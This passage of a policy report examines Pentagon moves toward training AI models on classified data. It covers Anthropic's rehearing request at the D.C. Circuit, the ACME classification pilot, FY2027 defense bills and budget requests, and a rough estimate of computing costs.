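On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that they will agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

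For now, the second designation makes it very unlikely that Anthropic will take part in any classified training. Even if the company wins, the Pentagon could probably still choose other suppliers. The September ruling may also weaken the position of companies that want limits on how the military uses a model trained on its data, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

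### The classification pilot

On 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. The Pentagon has six months to begin a small deployment, so the deployment may not start until April 2027. According to Lawrence, the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

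The pilot concerns original classification, in which an official first decides that a piece of information is secret and sets its classification level. Hundreds of officials can make such decisions. In a notice to industry in August, the Pentagon complained that these officials used outdated software, made many errors and often classified information too highly. It also had a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions.

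Lawrence gave no indication that the pilot will train models on classified material. A reference of this kind could work by retrieval. If an officer's paragraph mentioned the maintenance hours of the invented radar at Cape Orlan, the system would look up the decision that made those hours Secret and suggest the right marking. If officials later changed the decision, they would only have to update one entry.

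Engineers could also build such a tool by fine-tuning a model on old documents and their markings. If those documents were classified, this would be the kind of training that O'Donnell reported, though for a clerical task. But the model would learn to repeat the mistakes in the Pentagon's past decisions, including the habit of classifying too much.

Josh Wallin, who studies AI and defence at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification but might produce errors faster. He also warned that adversaries could piece together a secret from several declassified documents. A model that checks one document at a time would probably miss this risk.

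### Congress and the 2027 budget

Congress could use several bills for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, to authorise or pay for training AI models on classified data. None of the measures below is publicly known to do so.

| Measure | Most relevant part | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for the "AI Arsenal" | $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and secure data centers | Requested |
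| Pentagon request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" | $4.2 billion, with no published breakdown | Requested, dependent on a separate bill |
| Defense authorisation bill | Rules for deploying AI models and a plan for Top Secret networks, in a House draft | Passed by the House and a Senate committee by mid-October |
| Senate defense spending bill | Annual funding for the Pentagon | Committee draft in mid-November |
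| House intelligence authorisation bill | AI among its priorities | Approved by committee in July |

In May, a House subcommittee published its proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The bill would set policy and approve programs, but a spending bill would have to supply the money. Section 1521, the provision closest to the training plan, would order the Pentagon to modernise its networks for Top Secret information and special access programs, including their "artificial intelligence computing infrastructure". Such computers could train models, but analysts would also need them to run models.

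Section 1512 would create a faster way to approve and deploy AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms. Section 1501 would set up a program to report and investigate AI incidents, including those during development. If a trained model revealed a source's name to an office not authorized to know it, that might count as an incident, and the Pentagon would have a record of such leaks. The subcommittee's summary lists no section on training models with classified data, although the final law may differ from this draft.

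The budget requests are large but vague. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon wanted to expand its "portfolio of highly secure data centers" through the AI Arsenal. The $4.2 billion request for sovereign infrastructure does not specify which agency would spend the money, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The site takes "sovereign" to mean that the government would own and control the computers, and expects them to train and run military AI. This is a reasonable guess, but the budget line gives only a name and an amount.

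The $4.2 billion also depends entirely on reconciliation, a special budget procedure separate from annual spending bills. The Pentagon wants $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion budget to come through reconciliation as "mandatory" money, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to this approach. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee warned that temporary spending laws, which keep the government running when Congress misses its deadline, do not extend reconciliation money. It added that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier round of that money almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee's own bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal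 year. New data centers may therefore be delayed even if Congress agrees to pay for them.

The Pentagon would not need a new budget line to begin training, though. The earlier example of continued pretraining on ten million reports comes to about 6,700 chip-hours. If a commercial cloud charged $5 per chip-hour and a classified one charged ten times as much, the computing would cost

6,700 × $50 = $335,000

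Preparing the data and getting the approvals would cost more, but a first project could still fit within an existing contract, such as one of the prototype agreements worth up to $200 million.
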